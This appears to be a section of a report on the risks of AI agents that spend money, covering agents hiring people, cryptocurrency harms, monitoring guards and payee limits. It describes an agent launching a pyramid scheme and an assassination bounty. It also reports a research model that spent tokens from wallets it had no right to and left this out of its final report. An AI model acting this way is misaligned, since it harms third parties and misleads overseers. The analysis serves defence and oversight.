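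Agents can also pay people to do physical tasks. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests tasks such as inspecting a shop or collecting a package. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that by hiring people, an agent gains physical abilities such as driving and moving objects, and could use them to commit physical crimes.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 job posts on RentAHuman and found that software had submitted 32.7% of them. Some of that software may have been ordinary scripts, so the share submitted by AI agents is unknown. The paper documented six types of abuse, including credential fraud and automated reconnaissance. Seven simple screening rules could have caught the most blatant abuse with less than 2% false alarms, but the site didn't screen posts this way.

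RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, which protects the two sides of the deal but nobody else. If an agent hires someone to collect a package that belongs to a stranger, escrow returns the money if the attempt fails and pays out if the theft succeeds. When an agent buys the means to cause harm, cutting off access quickly matters more than getting the money back, since shutting down a rented server after ten minutes might stop an attack.

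### Marino and Juels's three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes such capabilities dangerous in new ways, because of four properties of blockchains:

- **Sovereignty.** No bank or government runs the network, so generally nobody can halt a payment or freeze an account.
- **Immutability.** Nobody can alter a recorded payment or, in most cases, a smart contract's code.
- **Pseudonymity.** The ledger shows addresses instead of names.
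- **Trustless transactions.** A smart contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

In one illustration of the harms an AI agent can cause, a user tells the agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and it launches a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract.

| Kind of harm | Properties behind it | What happens in the pyramid scheme |
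|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sovereignty and immutability | Nobody can remove the contract, which may keep taking victims' money after the agent stops running |
| Anonymity | Pseudonymity | Investigators can't trace the contract to the agent, so they can't stop it from launching more |
| Automaticity | Trustless transactions | The agent bets on politicians' deaths and offers an automatic reward to anyone who kills them |

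On autonomy, Marino and Juels go too far in claiming that these harms don't arise when agents use ordinary money. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and many exchanges must check the identities of customers who swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Marino and Juels expect agents to learn to avoid these controls, as human criminals do.

But human criminals also evade banks' controls. Bernard Madoff ran his investment fraud in dollars, through an ordinary bank account, for decades before it collapsed in 2008. A court-appointed trustee later recovered most of the money that investors had put in, which would have been much harder if Madoff had held it in ether at unknown addresses. Being able to stop a payment helps little until someone notices the fraud, but ordinary money is easier for victims to recover afterwards.

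If a pyramid scheme runs by itself as a smart contract and collects ether instead of a stablecoin, nobody can freeze its balance, and usually nobody can change its code.

Banks and blockchains differ less in anonymity than they appear to. Banks know who owns an account but often can't tell whether a person or an agent made a payment, so the harm agents do is hard to measure in either system. A blockchain at least makes every payment public, though people may not be monitoring them.

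*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case from 26 June 2026 in which OpenAI had asked a research model to get a trading app running on a test version of Ethereum. The model couldn't get free test tokens to pay the fees, so it searched 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them without permission. The model left this out of its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later by auditing old runs.

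The tokens had little real-world value, so there was almost nothing to refund. The case still supports Marino and Juels's warning that agents may find money nobody gave them. A spending cap would not have helped, because the model had no wallet of its own. An agent could also misuse a leaked bank password, but the bank would know whose account it was and might have to repay the owner.

The best argument for treating cryptocurrency as different in kind is that smart contracts can pay automatically. A lawyer or escrow company would refuse to hold a reward for an assassination, but a smart contract can hold one without anyone's agreement and pay it after the agent is gone. The contract depends on an outside source of information to confirm the death, and investigators might be able to shut that source down.

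Marino and Juels reply to critics by arguing that agents add scale, error and unintended goals. This applies equally to an agent with a credit card, so it is a good reason to worry about agents with any kind of money, but it doesn't support the contrast with ordinary money.

### Harm through many small purchases

Christiano illustrated his warning about small steps by imagining a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what the pieces were for.

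Purchases that are each valid and refundable could together cause harm that refunds do not undo. Suppose a restaurant's agent can spend up to $200 per order, and one supplier writes product descriptions that appeal to language models. Every week, the agent gives that supplier slightly more of the restaurant's orders. The prices are fair and the food arrives on time. After a year, the supplier has nearly all the orders, the other suppliers have dropped the restaurant as a customer, and prices start to rise.

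Refunding any one order would change nothing, and two-thirds of the year's card payments would be past the usual 120-day limit for disputes. If thousands of restaurants used agents built on the same model, some of the other suppliers might have closed. A cap on total spending wouldn't help, because the restaurant spends the same amount throughout. The owner would have to notice how the orders were shifting and work out why.

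That example is hypothetical, and the documented failures are faster and cruder. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a report from Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant about a financial company's accounting agent. The agent kept trying to fix a corrupted record, making more than 15,000 paid software requests in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. The loop also disrupted live business transactions, and a refund wouldn't undo that disruption.

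Repetition separates these cases from ordinary human error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent can repeat the error in every order the page influences. In its example, the agent places 40 orders before anyone looks.

Software can check some sequences of actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once an agent has read any data, requires approval before the agent sends anything to an unapproved destination. They applied it to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks, and the guard would have paused all 29. A simpler rule, which required approval only when an agent changed something, would have paused 18. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

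The researchers had to decide in advance to treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and all 11 extra catches came from that decision. Someone could similarly write a rule that flags any supplier whose share of orders doubles, but a rule for a gradual change that nobody has thought of is much harder to write.

### How far ordinary shopping escapes these problems

The best reply is that most delegated spending is not like this. People ask agents to buy groceries, lamps and printer paper. If an agent buys the wrong dozen eggs for $31.43, the harm is unlikely to be much more than that amount, whoever ends up paying. The purchase gives the agent no new abilities, and a better decision next week corrects the mistake.

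Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, took 80% of the sampled actions. But nearly half of the actions involved software development, so the sample is a weak guide to shopping. Financial transactions were among the riskiest groups, although Anthropic suspects that many of the high-risk actions were tests.

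Anthropic also had to judge each action separately, so it would miss a problem like the restaurant's. Automated cryptocurrency trading received an average risk score of 2.2 out of 10, perhaps because a single trade rarely looks alarming.

Limits on payees and categories can prevent many unwanted purchases that a limit on amount would allow. A $50 cap allows $50 of server time as well as $50 of groceries, but an agent that can pay only supermarkets can't rent a server. Card categories describe the shop, not the item, so an agent restricted to supermarkets could still buy gift cards and spend them elsewhere. Cryptocurrency addresses have no categories, so the user would need a list of approved recipients.

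The reply becomes weaker as the price of an action tells the user less about the harm it could do.

| Financial authority | Does the reply cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Yes, for ordinary goods | Price is a good guide to the possible harm. Travel on fixed dates, publishing, server rental and hired help need separate approval |
| Paying invoices | Mostly, for known suppliers | The agent can pay only approved accounts, and software can match each invoice to an order. A late payment could still interrupt deliveries |
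| Treasury management | Only partly | Payee limits prevent theft, but moving money between a company's own accounts can leave it short of cash |
| Trading | No | Losses can exceed the amount paid, and large trades also move prices for other people |
| Deploying smart contracts | No | A contract that is cheap to launch can take other people's money for years |

An agent that decides where a company keeps its cash can do serious harm without losing any money. Suppose it moves $1 million into a 90-day deposit to earn slightly more interest, and the company then can't pay its staff on Friday. The bank is an approved payee, and the company will get the full $1 million back with interest, but some of the staff may have missed their rent by then. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that keeps enough cash available for the next payroll rather than a right to reverse payments.
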